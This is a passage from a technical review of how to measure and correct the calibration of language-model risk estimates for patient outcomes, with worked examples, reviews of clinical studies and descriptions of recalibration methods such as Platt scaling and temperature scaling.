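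Good calibration in ETHOS or the Tokyo simulator is no evidence that counting a chatbot's answers will give calibrated risk estimates. The argument for trusting a record simulator's probabilities is that it learns how often one event follows another in the care of real patients. A chatbot learns mainly from text, where unusual cases may get more attention than routine recoveries, and its later training changes the probabilities further.

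## Measuring calibration

No single number is enough to judge calibration, because each measure can miss errors that another would catch. An invented example shows how they work. Suppose a language model has estimated the 30-day risk of death for 1,000 laparotomy patients and, to keep the arithmetic simple, produced only two different values:

| Predicted risk | Patients | Expected deaths | Actual deaths | Death rate |
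|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 40 | 24 | 3% |
| 35% | 200 | 70 | 40 | 20% |
| Average 11% | 1,000 | 110 | 64 | 6.4% |

The predicted risks are too high in both groups, but they are still informative, since patients in the second group died nearly seven times as often as those in the first. The AUROC is 0.73, counting pairs of patients with the same predicted risk as half right.

### Too high or too extreme

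The simplest check compares the mean predicted risk, which was 11%, with the share of patients who died, which was 6.4%. The ratio of observed to expected deaths is 64/110, or 0.58. A ratio below 1 means the model overestimates risk.

A second check asks whether the risks are spread too widely or too narrowly. It fits a straight line to the log odds, where $p$ is the predicted risk:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{died})}{1-P(\text{died})} = \alpha + \beta \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

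The log odds of the two predicted risks are −2.94 and −0.62, and those of the two death rates are −3.48 and −1.39. The calibration slope $\beta$ is therefore 2.09/2.33, or about 0.90, and the intercept $\alpha$ is about −0.83. A slope below 1 means the predicted risks are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close together. Here the slope is fairly close to 1, so the main error is that the predicted risks are too high overall.

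Studies report two different intercepts under the same name. The −0.83 is the line's height where the predicted log odds are zero, which corresponds to a predicted risk of 50%. No patient in this cohort had a predicted risk of 50%. Van Calster and colleagues instead fix the slope at 1 and fit only the intercept, which gives about −0.67. This version is easier to interpret because it means the odds of death were typically about half what the model predicted ($e^{-0.67} \approx 0.51$).

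Averages can hide errors that cancel out. If 500 patients have a predicted risk of 1%, another 500 have 9%, and 25 die in each group, the ratio of observed to expected deaths is 1. But both groups had a 5% risk, so the difference between their predictions was meaningless, and the calibration slope is 0. Van Calster and colleagues point out in *Calibration* that even an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 don't guarantee good calibration, because a straight line can miss a curve that is too high in the middle and too low at the ends.

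### Binned error

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the binned measure that many of the language model studies report. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ patients, with a mean predicted risk $\bar p_b$ and an observed death rate $\bar y_b$, then

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar p_b - \bar y_b\right|$$

For the cohort of 1,000, this is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.046.

ECE depends on how patients are grouped into bins. The usual choice is ten bins of equal width, which puts the patients at 1% and 9% from the last example into the same bin. Their ECE is then 0, but it is 0.04 if each group has its own bin. This is a serious problem when measuring calibration in surgical patients, many of whom have risks under 10%. A model could place these patients above or below a hospital's 5% threshold for critical care at random and still have an excellent ECE. Bins with equal numbers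 of patients are a better choice.

Chance also raises the ECE, because taking absolute values stops random errors in different bins from cancelling. Even if the risks of 5% and 35% had been exactly right, the ECE would have averaged about 0.01 for the 1,000 patients and about 0.03 for 100 patients. A small study therefore tends to have a higher ECE than a large one, even when their estimates are equally well calibrated.

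Many papers on language models use "ECE" for a different calculation. They use only the probability of the model's most likely answer and check how often that answer is right. For "died" or "survived", the two versions usually agree, but with three outcomes the version based on the most likely answer ignores how the model divides the remaining probability. A model that gave every patient 64% for recovery, 25% for readmission and 11% for death would get a perfect score if 64% recovered, even if 25% died and only 11% were readmitted. Calculating the error for each outcome separately is safer for patient risk.

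### Calibration curves

A calibration curve shows at which levels of predicted risk the errors occur. Predicted risk is on the horizontal axis and the observed death rate is on the vertical axis, so perfect predictions lie on the diagonal. The invented cohort gives two points, (5%, 3%) and (35%, 20%), both below the diagonal. With real predictions, a program can plot one point per bin or fit a smooth curve through the individual patients. A smooth curve avoids the choice of bins, but its shape depends on the smoothing method.

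The curve needs a confidence band because a few deaths can shift it substantially. For the 200 patients with a predicted risk of 35%, the 95% interval for the death rate runs from about 15% to 26%, so chance is unlikely to explain the overestimate. If the group had only 20 patients and four deaths, the interval would run from 8% to 42%, and the 35% prediction would look acceptable.

Some studies replace the band with the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which gives a p-value for the difference between predicted and observed deaths. Van Calster and colleagues advise against it in both of their papers. The test doesn't show the size or direction of the error. Because the p-value depends on sample size, a model can pass in a small study despite badly wrong risk estimates, or fail in a very large one because of trivial errors.

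Risk estimates can have a good calibration curve for all patients and still be miscalibrated for a subgroup. Suppose someone corrects the 35% to 20%, the actual death rate in that group of 200 patients. If 30 of the 100 patients over 80 die, but only 10 of the 100 younger patients do, then 20% is too low for the older patients and too high for the younger ones, even though the overall curve sits on the diagonal. Van Calster and colleagues suggest drawing separate curves for important subgroups, and do so for women before and after menopause in their ovarian tumour data. Calibration for every combination of characteristics isn't achievable in practice, so the choice of subgroups matters. Age, sex and ethnicity are obvious choices. For a language model, the length and language of the patient's notes seem worth adding.

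### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The Brier score for the cohort is 0.0601. Giving every patient the average risk of 6.4% would score 0.0599, which is slightly better, even though the average can't distinguish between any two patients. The reason is that the Brier score combines calibration with discrimination. For groups $g$ of patients with the same predicted risk $p_g$ and a death rate $o_g$, and an overall death rate $o$,

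$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}(p_g - o_g)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}(o_g - o)^2}_{\text{separation}} + \underbrace{o(1-o)}_{\text{average risk}}$$

The three terms are 0.0048, 0.0046 and 0.0599. The model's overestimates raised the score by 0.0048, slightly more than the 0.0046 by which its separation of high-risk from low-risk patients lowered it. If the model had given risks of 3% and 20%, the first term would be zero and the score would fall to 0.0553, but the AUROC would still be 0.73.

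The last term depends only on how common the outcome is, so Brier scores from different groups of patients aren't comparable. A score of 0.06 is poor here but would be excellent if half the patients died. The scaled Brier score partly corrects for this. It is 1 minus the ratio of the Brier score to the score obtained by giving every patient the average risk. The scaled score is −0.3% for the original risks and 7.7% for the corrected ones.

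The logarithmic score is another name for the cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln q$ for the probability $q$ given to what actually happened. It rates the same predictions differently (lower is again better):

| Predictions | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Original risks, 5% and 35% | 0.0601 | 0.223 |
| Average risk for everyone, 6.4% | 0.0599 | 0.238 |
| Corrected risks, 3% and 20% | 0.0553 | 0.208 |

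The model's original risks clearly beat predicting the average risk for everyone on the logarithmic score. This score penalizes a low prediction more heavily than the Brier score does when the patient dies. The average gives all 64 patients who died a risk of 6.4%, whereas the model had given 40 of them 35%. So a Brier score slightly worse than the average's doesn't prove that a model is useless.

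Both scores are strictly proper, which means that in the long run the true probabilities, and only those, get the best score. For a patient with a true risk $r$, the expected Brier score of a prediction $p$ is

$$(p - r)^2 + r(1 - r)$$

which is lowest at $p = r$. The mean absolute error looks similar but lacks this property. It would be 0.111 for the corrected risks and 0.064 for a model that wrote 0% for everyone, so anyone choosing a prompt by absolute error would end up with a prompt that denies that patients die. Accuracy has a similar fault. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated a model for ovarian cancer, every strictly proper measure improved, while most of the summary measures based on yes-or-no classification got worse.

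### Scoring a whole distribution

A forecast that gives probabilities for recovery, readmission and death needs a score that covers all three outcomes. The Brier score can be extended to do this by adding up the squared errors for each outcome. With only two outcomes, the extended score is twice the usual one, and papers don't always make clear which version they use.

The logarithmic score needs no change, but if even one patient dies after the model gave death a probability of 0, the average score over all patients becomes infinite and can't be used for comparisons. This happens often when the probabilities come from counting sampled answers. As with averaged log odds, the usual fix is to raise every zero to a small value, such as 0.001, and then rescale the other probabilities. Evaluators have to choose this value before the test, because it can determine which method scores best.

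Neither of these scores takes account of the order of the outcomes. The ranked probability score does, by comparing cumulative probabilities. If the outcomes run from best to worst, $F_k$ is the predicted probability of outcome $k$ or better, and $O_k$ is 1 if the patient's actual outcome was $k$ or better and 0 otherwise, then

$$\mathrm{RPS} = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} (F_k - O_k)^2$$

The pooled distribution for the 74-year-old woman has probabilities of 0.64 for recovery, 0.25 for readmission and 0.11 for death, so the cumulative probabilities are 0.64 and 0.89. If she recovers, the ranked probability score is $0.36^2 + 0.11^2$, or 0.142. A forecast with the readmission and death probabilities swapped would score 0.192, which is worse, because it puts more probability on death, the outcome furthest from recovery. The Brier and logarithmic scores would each be the same for both forecasts if she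 recovers.

With three outcomes, the ranked score is the sum of the ordinary Brier scores for two questions, "Will the patient be readmitted or die?" and "Will the patient die?" The ranked score makes sense only when everyone accepts the order of the outcomes. Readmission plausibly falls between recovery and death, but possible diagnoses have no such order.

### Whether the risks improve decisions

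None of these measures shows whether a hospital would make better decisions with the model than without it. For that, Van Calster and colleagues recommend net benefit, which counts the patients correctly selected for treatment and subtracts a penalty for those treated unnecessarily. At a risk threshold $t$,

$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{N} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{N} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

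The weight comes from the threshold. At 10%, each false positive counts for a ninth of a true positive. A model is worth using only if it beats both treating everyone and treating no one, which has a net benefit of 0. These are the results for the cohort:

| Threshold | Original risks | Corrected risks | Treat everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.015 | 0.032 | 0.015 |
| 10% | 0.022 | 0.022 | −0.040 |
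| 30% | −0.029 | 0 | −0.337 |

At a 10% threshold, the overestimates do no harm because doctors would select the same 200 patients using either set of risks. At 5%, doctors using the original risks would send all 1,000 patients to critical care, so the model is no more useful than a policy of treating everyone. At 30%, they would treat 200 patients whose real risk is only 20%, and the hospital would do better to ignore the model. A decision curve plots net benefit over the range of thresholds that doctors might reasonably use.

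A model can discriminate well and still add little benefit. The ovarian cancer model ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 in the data that Van Calster and colleagues analysed, where 434 of 894 women had a malignant tumour. At a 10% threshold, its net benefit was 0.44. Giving every woman the more extensive surgery would have a net benefit of 0.43, calculated from the same counts, which is nearly as high because cancer was so common in this group.

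Calculating net benefit from old records also requires assuming that acting on the predictions won't change their accuracy. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can harm patients even if its calibration and discrimination remain good after a hospital starts using it. If doctors withhold intensive treatment from patients with a high predicted risk, and those patients die for lack of it, the deaths will appear to confirm the predictions. Ruling out such harm requires a study comparing patients' outcomes with and without the model.

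### How many deaths a test needs

The precision of a calibration test depends mainly on how many patients had the outcome. A common rule is to have at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it to estimate the AUROC and calibration slope, and 200 of each for a calibration curve. At the audit's death rate of 8.1%, 200 deaths would require about 2,470 laparotomy patients, or nearly 25,000 calls at ten per patient. Repeated calls don't reduce the number of patients needed, because each patient has only one outcome.

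Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, treat such rules as a starting point, because the number also depends on how widely the predicted risks are spread. They illustrate this with a model that predicts whether patients in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate, which 43% of them did. They simulated 100 studies of 100 patients each, in which the model's risks were exactly right. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed rate ranged from about 0 to 30% across studies, which means many of the studies would have made a correct model look miscalibrated.

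For a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 on the calibration slope, Riley and colleagues calculated that a study of this model needs 949 patients, of whom 408 would deteriorate. This is how far the curves typically varied between simulated studies of different sizes:

| Patients | Patients with the outcome | Typical spread of the curves |
|---|---|---|
| 233 | 100 | 20–25 points |
| 466 | 200 | 15–20 points |
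| 949 | 408 | 5–15 points |
| 2,137 | 918 | 5–10 points |

In another applied example, *External validation of clinical prediction models* arrived at 531 outcome events, again far more than the rule suggests.

The invented cohort has only 64 deaths. The predicted risks are still clearly too high, since the 95% interval for the ratio of observed to expected deaths is about 0.46 to 0.74. But the slope of 0.90 can't be interpreted with so few deaths, because its interval is 0.67 to 1.13. Narrowing that interval to a width of 0.3 would take about 2,340 patients and 150 deaths. A subgroup analysis needs enough deaths within the subgroup, which is often the hardest requirement to meet.

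### Patients the model can't have seen

The patients in a test should have been in hospital after the model's training ended. Data on earlier patients may have been in the training text, for example in a published case report or a public database. The model could then reproduce their outcomes from memory, and the test would overstate how well it predicts. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, a review of radiology research, points out that it is hard to be sure test data are independent of the training data, because these models train on vast amounts of openly available data.

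The relevant date is the end of all training, including later fine-tuning, and a company may update a model without changing its name. Recent patients also give a fairer test of the model under current care, because death rates and treatments change. But one hospital may need years to record 200 deaths after that date, and by then the model will probably be obsolete. Combining recent records from several hospitals is the obvious way to shorten the wait.

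The prompt can also reveal the outcome. *Foot Posture Outweighs Habitual Footwear in Discriminating Concurrent Lower-Limb Pain in Children*, a machine-learning study, found that keeping the variable for where a child had pain raised the AUROC from about 0.96 to exactly 1, because one of its values was "no pain". Similarly, a clinical note written on day 31 could reveal the outcome when the model is estimating a 30-day risk. The study recommends that researchers explain why each variable is available before the outcome is known, and that they report calibration as well as discrimination. It says TRIPOD+AI, the 2024 checklist for reporting prediction models, already requires both.

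### Refusals and unreadable answers

Some replies will contain no usable risk estimate. The model may decline to estimate a patient's chance of dying, leave out an outcome, or give a range instead of a single number. Excluding these patients can distort the overall calibration result.

Suppose the model refuses to answer for 50 of the 1,000 patients, and 20 of those 50 die. Excluding the 50 lowers the death rate from 6.4% to 4.6%, and the Brier score for giving everyone the average risk falls from 0.060 to 0.044. A model could appear to improve by about a quarter simply by refusing the difficult cases. Two models that refuse different patients would also be scored on different sets of patients.

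A fair procedure keeps every patient in the analysis and fixes the rules in advance:

1. Repeat a failed call up to a set number of times, and count every failure.
2. If some of a patient's calls succeed, pool those, and report how many patients had fewer answers than planned.
3. If none succeeds, use whatever the hospital would use in practice, such as the risk from its existing formula or the average risk among earlier patients.
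4. Report the results for all patients first, then separately for those with usable answers.

The program should never record a missing answer as 0%. It should also flag numbers that could be either percentages or fractions, because reading "0.5%" as the fraction 0.5 would record a 0.5% risk of death as 50%.

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) extends TRIPOD+AI to language models with a checklist of 19 main items and 50 subitems. Researchers who follow it should report the model's version and last training date, the dates of the oldest and newest text in the training and test data, the prompts, the temperature, the treatment of missing data, and the numbers of patients and outcome events. If they predict outcomes, they should also report how they obtained the probabilities. Researchers who average repeated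 answers should therefore give the number of calls per patient and the pooling rule. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, a review that applied the checklist to research on kidney disease, found that many studies left out details of their prompts and how they ran the model.

### Tests against known probabilities

A patient's true risk can't be observed, so testing calibration on patients requires data that include hundreds of deaths. Invented problems avoid this because their exact probabilities are known. *Intern-Decision* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) tested a small model with 4 billion parameters on 96 such problems. In one, a drawer holds six red socks and four blue ones, and someone removes three red socks. The probability that the next sock drawn at random is blue is then exactly 4/7. Other problems involve dice, repeated tests for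 a defect and hidden states that change over time.

When the true probabilities $q_k$ are known, the expected Brier score of a forecast $p_k$ needs no random outcomes at all:

$$\mathrm{E}[\text{Brier}] = \sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2 + 1 - \sum_k q_k^2$$

Only the first sum is the model's fault. For a fair die, even a perfect forecast scores 5/6.

Zhu and colleagues read the model's token probabilities, then adjusted them with a temperature of 1.99 fitted on separate data. The average expected Brier score fell from 0.628 to 0.550, and the ECE fell from 0.213 to 0.089. But the adjustment made at least one estimate worse. In one version of the Monty Hall problem, a player picks one of three doors, and a host who knows where the prize is opens an empty one. The probability that the prize is behind the player's door is 1/3. The model's estimate was 0.35 before the adjustment and 0.42 after it.

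The cases about everyday evidence, such as tests with a stated base rate, are the closest to diagnosis. They had the highest ECE after the adjustment, at 0.210, though there were only 16 of them. The 96 cases also contain only 48 separate problems, each with the options in two orders. A test like this is also an easy first check for averaged stated distributions. It can reveal that a model handles probabilities badly, but good results on problems about socks don't show that the model can accurately estimate how often laparotomy patients die.

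Yamin, Tang and colleagues used four diagnosis tasks in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (February 2026). For heart disease and diabetes, they derived reference probabilities from large sets of real records, using only combinations of characteristics shared by at least 100 people. These references are less exact than the odds for a die, since a rate of 10% among 100 people has a standard error of three percentage points. For fever and crying in children, they took the reference probabilities from probability models built by a specialist.

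One study mainly tested whether a model's stated probability contains all the information that its decisions reveal. The model gave a probability in one conversation and, in another, chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability is a full summary, also knowing the decision shouldn't help predict whether the patient has the condition. In all 16 combinations of model and task, a statistical test found that the decision carried extra information, though usually only a small amount. Adding the decision cut the squared prediction error by an average of 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

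Part of this gap may be noise. Repeating the same request produced probabilities with a standard deviation of about 10 points, so a separate decision is partly a second noisy measurement of the same estimate. Recalibration didn't close the gap, but averaging several stated probabilities might narrow it.

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the probabilities fit together, which requires no patient outcomes. Suppose a model puts the woman's risk of death at 30% if she develops kidney failure and 5% if she doesn't, and gives kidney failure a probability of 20%. Her overall risk should then be

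$$0.2 \times 0.30 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.10$$

and a stated risk of 11% would be nearly consistent with this. The language models were usually much less consistent than an ordinary statistical model trained on the reference probabilities, and none of them was consistently the best. Failing the check proves that at least one of the numbers is wrong. Passing it proves little, because a model that put every patient's risk at 50%, with or without kidney failure, would pass perfectly.

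## Checking the method against medical results and correcting it

No study yet seems to have collected several stated distributions per patient at a high temperature, averaged them and compared the averages with the patients' actual outcomes. The evidence comes from studies of parts of the method, in which recent models usually rank patients fairly well but often overestimate their risk, in one case by a factor of at least two. A simple correction can remove much of this error, but a hospital that knows the outcomes of hundreds of past patients can usually do better by training an ordinary statistical model.

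### The closest tests

The nearest study averages stated risks of a single outcome. Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025), in *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness*, looked at 500 emergency patients in a coronary care unit. They gave language models the laboratory results from each patient's first 48 hours and asked for the risk of death in hospital. If $q(x, \varepsilon)$ is the risk that a model states for patient $x$ when the random draws come out as $\varepsilon$, the quantity they study is

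$$\bar q(x) = \int q(x, \varepsilon)\, p(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon$$

An average of repeated answers estimates the same thing. But the study compares prompts with each other, so it doesn't help much in deciding whether averaging is better than asking once, or which temperature to use.

Kobayashi and colleagues separate two gaps. The first is between the true risks and the best estimates that any prompt could get from the model. The second is between those best estimates and the ones that a particular prompt gets. Averaging more calls closes neither gap, because $\bar q$ already assumes unlimited sampling.

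Doctors order some tests, such as lactate, only when they are worried, so a missing result can itself be a good sign. The models didn't account for this on their own, even when the prompt listed the test as "Not measured", but they did adjust their risk estimates when instructed to consider missing tests. Adding example patients with known outcomes also brought the estimates closer to the true rates, but in some cases it made the models overconfident.

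*SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) also had both repeated answers and outcomes to compare them with. The researchers asked small commercial models for the probability that a student would screen positive on a depression questionnaire, given the student's age, sex and scores on other questionnaires. They repeated the request ten times for each of 2,258 students at a temperature of 0.1. With a cut-off of 50%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini changed its classification at least once for 23.6% of students, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for 1.5%.

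Yang and colleagues then pooled the yes-or-no classifications instead of the probabilities. For GPT-5.4 mini, a majority vote raised macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives both groups equal weight, from 0.730 to 0.734, a difference that could easily be chance. This is only weak evidence against averaging, because a vote helps only with students near the cut-off and the answers vary little at such a low temperature.

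In *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026) come closer to a full outcome distribution by having GPT-5.6-Sol predict survival curves, which give the probability that a cancer patient is still alive at each point in time. The model has no temperature setting, but they ran one of their two datasets three times. A patient's predicted survival time had a standard deviation of 0.23 years between runs. The average error was 2.35 years for lung cancer and 5.52 years for prostate cancer, so averaging the three runs could have removed very little of that error.

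### How well the risks matched outcomes

The best calibration in this group of studies comes from a Turkish hospital. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (2026) studied patients with bleeding around the brain from a burst aneurysm, some of whom develop a dangerous shortage of blood flow to the brain days later. The researchers used the ordinary ChatGPT website to ask GPT-5.5 Thinking for the probability of this complication, once with the data from day 1, once with day 3 added and once with day 5 added, each time in a new chat. The main analysis covers 201 patients, of whom 60 had the complication.

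| Data in the prompt | AUROC | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.703 | −0.04 | 0.81 |
| Days 1 and 3 | 0.709 | −0.24 | 0.90 |
| Days 1, 3 and 5 | 0.747 | −0.35 | 0.97 |

The day-1 risks were about right on average but somewhat too extreme. By day 5 the spread was good, but the odds of the complication were only about 0.7 times what the model predicted. The Brier scores were between 0.183 and 0.189, compared with 0.209 when everyone was given the average risk. With 60 events, these figures are all uncertain. The apparent gain from later data is also doubtful, because 16 patients already showed signs of the complication by day 5. Without them, the AUROC was about 0.70 or 0.71 at all three time points.

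Ay and colleagues repeated the requests two more times for 20 patients. The risk estimates differed by 3.9 points on average between repeats, with an intraclass correlation of 0.968. Noise therefore made up only about 3% of the variation, and removing it by averaging repeated estimates would raise the day-1 slope from 0.81 to roughly 0.83. The model's confidence ratings for its risk estimates were nearly useless for telling right predictions from wrong ones, averaging about 74% when the prediction was right and 73% when it was wrong.

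GPT-5.3 Instant did much worse on deaths from bleeding inside the brain. In *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave it 18 facts about each of 435 intensive care patients in Taiwan, 86 of whom died in hospital. They ran each of four prompts once, with all 435 patients in a single request. The AUROC was good, between 0.861 and 0.874. Kuo and colleagues did no formal calibration analysis, but their sensitivity and specificity figures show a large overestimate.

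With the plainest prompt, 237 patients got a risk of at least 50%, and 149 of these got at least 86%. Only 65 of the 149 died, or 44%. Even if every other risk was as low as these counts allow, the average predicted risk was at least

$$\frac{149 \times 0.86 + 88 \times 0.50}{435} \approx 0.40$$

when 20% of the patients died. The same counts put the Brier score at 0.18 or more, worse than the 0.16 from giving every patient the average risk.

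In the depression study, the better prompts beat the average but still overestimated risk. Among the 2,186 second-year students, the calibration intercept and slope were −0.95 and 0.89 for GPT-5.4 mini, and −1.21 and 1.04 for Gemini 3 Flash. When Gemini's estimate was a 50% chance of a positive screen, the fitted chance was about 23%. The outcome was a questionnaire score from the same survey, so the study tested screening rather than forecasting.

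The cancer predictions erred in the same direction, with GPT-5.6-Sol increasingly underestimating survival at longer horizons for nearly all the cancers. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues also used a test called D-calibration, which checks, for example, that about a tenth of patients die while their predicted survival probability is still above 90%. According to their results section, the model failed this test for all five cancers in both datasets, but their discussion makes an exception for colorectal and prostate cancer in one dataset, which would leave eight failures out of ten.

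### Why the results differ

A model may contain a lot of information about a disease but little about how common the outcome is in a particular group of patients. Ordinary statistical models trained on local data can have the same problem, and their estimates can be as far off as a chatbot's. In the depression study, Yang and colleagues trained two such models on first-year students, 16.3% of whom screened positive, and tested them on third-years, 27.9% of whom did. XGBoost underestimated the third-years' risk, with an intercept of 0.46, while logistic regression overestimated it, with an intercept of −1.20. The researchers had given the two outcomes equal total weight in training, which makes a model predict as if half of all students screen positive.

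Examples in the prompt can have a similar effect. One prompt in the brain-haemorrhage mortality study included example patients, all of whom had died. With that prompt, 69% of the patients got an estimated risk of at least 50%, up from 54% without examples. The deaths in the examples probably contributed to the increase.

Wording can change calibration dramatically while hardly affecting the ranking. These are the Brier scores for the second-year students, for whom the average risk scores 0.185:

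| Prompt | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.168 | 0.173 | 0.294 |
| Task and detailed rules | 0.176 | 0.163 | 0.286 |
| Rules and one example of each outcome | 0.157 | 0.178 | 0.195 |
| Rules and two examples of each outcome | 0.153 | 0.175 | 0.167 |

Gemini's AUROC stayed between 0.81 and 0.84 throughout, so the examples apparently improved the scale of its estimates more than its ability to identify which students were at risk. Claude's Brier score was slightly worse with the examples than with the rules alone, so a prompt that calibrates one model may not work for another.

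Older models failed at the more basic task of ranking patients by risk. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at a temperature of 0 on 1,500 records from each of two hospitals. The models had to predict discharge within 24 hours and a move to intensive care within 24 hours. GPT-4 had AUROCs of 0.629 and 0.602, and GPT-3.5 was close to chance on both tasks. Recalibration would have been no use for GPT-3.5, because it preserves a model's ranking of patients and GPT-3.5 had almost no ranking to preserve.

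This study also shows how a Brier score can mislead. On the intensive care task, GPT-3.5 had a better (lower) score than GPT-4, 0.060 compared with 0.219, although GPT-4 ranked patients better. GPT-3.5 probably gave nearly everyone a very low risk, which produces a good Brier score when few patients need intensive care.

In the three recent studies of single stated risks, the outcome affected 20 to 30% of people. Death after a laparotomy is rarer, at 8.1%, so the same error in the odds would matter more. If a model doubles everyone's odds, a true risk of 30% becomes 46%, about 1.5 times the true risk. A true risk of 8.1% becomes 15%, which is nearly twice the true risk and moves the patient from below a 10% threshold to above it.

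### Correcting the risks

Recalibration uses earlier patients to learn how the stated risks relate to real ones:

1. Fix everything that affects the risks, including the model version, prompt, temperature, number of calls and pooling rule.
2. Produce pooled risks for earlier patients whose outcomes the hospital knows.
3. Fit a function that turns these risks into better ones.
4. Test the corrected risks on patients who played no part in the fitting.

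The averaging has to come before the correction. Noise makes single answers more extreme than averages, so a correction function fitted to single answers would make averages too moderate.

The simplest function is an intercept update, which adds the same number $\alpha$ to every patient's log odds:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \alpha + \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The best $\alpha$ is the one that makes the average corrected risk equal the observed rate. Platt scaling, or logistic recalibration, also multiplies the log odds by a slope $\beta$, so it can correct risks that are too extreme or too close together. Some software applies Platt scaling to the probability instead of its log odds. That changes even well-calibrated risks, so it is worth checking which version a program uses.

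The invented cohort of 1,000 laparotomy patients shows the difference. The death rate was 3% among patients with a predicted risk of 5%, and 20% among those with a predicted risk of 35%. The last column shows what would happen to the 74-year-old woman's 11% estimate.

| Correction | 5% becomes | 35% becomes | 11% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept update | 2.6% | 21.5% | 5.9% |
| Platt scaling | 3.0% | 20.0% | 6.2% |
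| Temperature scaling | 2.4% | 31.4% | 6.7% |

Temperature scaling divides the log odds by a number $\tau$ without adding a constant. It suits a model whose probabilities are too close to 0 and 1. Here the model overestimates everyone's risk, and no single $\tau$ can fix that. The best value, about 0.79, overcorrects the low risks and barely corrects the high ones.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher stated risk never means a lower real one. Suppose four groups of equal size have stated risks of 4%, 8%, 12% and 20%, and death rates of 2%, 7%, 5% and 15%. The two middle groups are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and gives both 6%. Isotonic regression can fit a curve of almost any shape, but it needs more data than fitting a straight line does, and it gives some patients with different stated risks the same corrected risk.

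Beta calibration is a compromise with three adjustable numbers:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = c + a \ln p - b \ln(1-p)$$

When $a$ and $b$ are equal, this is Platt scaling on the log odds. When they differ, $a$ mostly controls the correction for low risks, and $b$ mostly controls it for high risks.

A correction can carry over to a new group, though imperfectly. Gemini's intercept was −1.21 for the second-year students and −0.93 for the third-years, with slopes close to 1 in both groups. An intercept update fitted to the second-years and applied to the third-years would have left an error of about 0.28 in the other direction, making the odds off by a factor of 1.3 instead of 2.5.

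### Correcting a whole distribution

With three outcomes, temperature scaling works on the logarithms of the stated probabilities:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

Temperature scaling normally puts a model's raw scores through the softmax function. Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, point out that it is easy to mistakenly use the stated probabilities as those scores. The woman's probabilities of 0.64, 0.25 and 0.11 would then become 0.44, 0.30 and 0.26, even with $\tau = 1$. With three outcomes and $\tau = 1$, the mistake never produces a risk below 21%. Taking logarithms of the stated probabilities first avoids the problem, and the results add to 1 even when the stated numbers don't. As when averaging log odds, the program first has to replace any 0 with a small positive number.

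They tested the correct version on film reviews, short emotional messages and requests to a voice assistant, using two Claude models and Mixtral, all from 2023 or 2024. The ECE fell in all 18 comparisons, including from 0.169 to 0.049 for Mixtral on the emotional messages, but the logarithmic score got worse for one of the Claude models on those messages. The same model needed a $\tau$ of 0.64 for film reviews and 1.67 for the voice assistant, so $\tau$ has to be set for each task. All of these texts had a correct label, whereas a patient's outcome is still uncertain when the risk is estimated.

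The lack of an intercept is a serious drawback for patient outcomes. If a model overestimates deaths and underestimates recoveries for every patient, flattening or sharpening the distribution won't help much. A better first step seems to be multiplying each outcome's probability by its own constant and rescaling the results to add to 1, which is the three-outcome equivalent of an intercept update.

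### When a correction makes decisions worse

Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, compared Platt scaling, isotonic regression and beta calibration on three medical tasks: predicting death from sepsis within 30 days, detecting the spread of gastric cancer to lymph nodes, and identifying the type of acute leukaemia. They put 10, 20 or 50 patients with known outcomes in the prompt and asked GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B to classify a new patient in a word or two. They took the probability of that answer from the model's token probabilities, so the results don't apply directly to risks that a model states in its answer. Each test used 400 patients.

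The uncorrected probabilities were nearly all close to 0 or 1, and their Brier scores were very poor. All three corrections brought the scores to about the level of the best ordinary models. But Platt scaling gave a clearly lower net benefit than the other two, and for gastric cancer and leukaemia it was lower than with no correction at all. Bigan and Dufour say this happened because Platt scaling squeezed all the probabilities into a narrow range.

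In the invented cohort, a correction can improve the Brier score but lead to worse decisions. Suppose it changes the 5% and 35% estimates to 6% and 8%. The average estimate is now exactly right, at 6.4%, and the Brier score improves from 0.0601 to 0.0589. But no patient's estimate reaches 10% any more, so the net benefit at a 10% threshold falls from 0.022 to zero.

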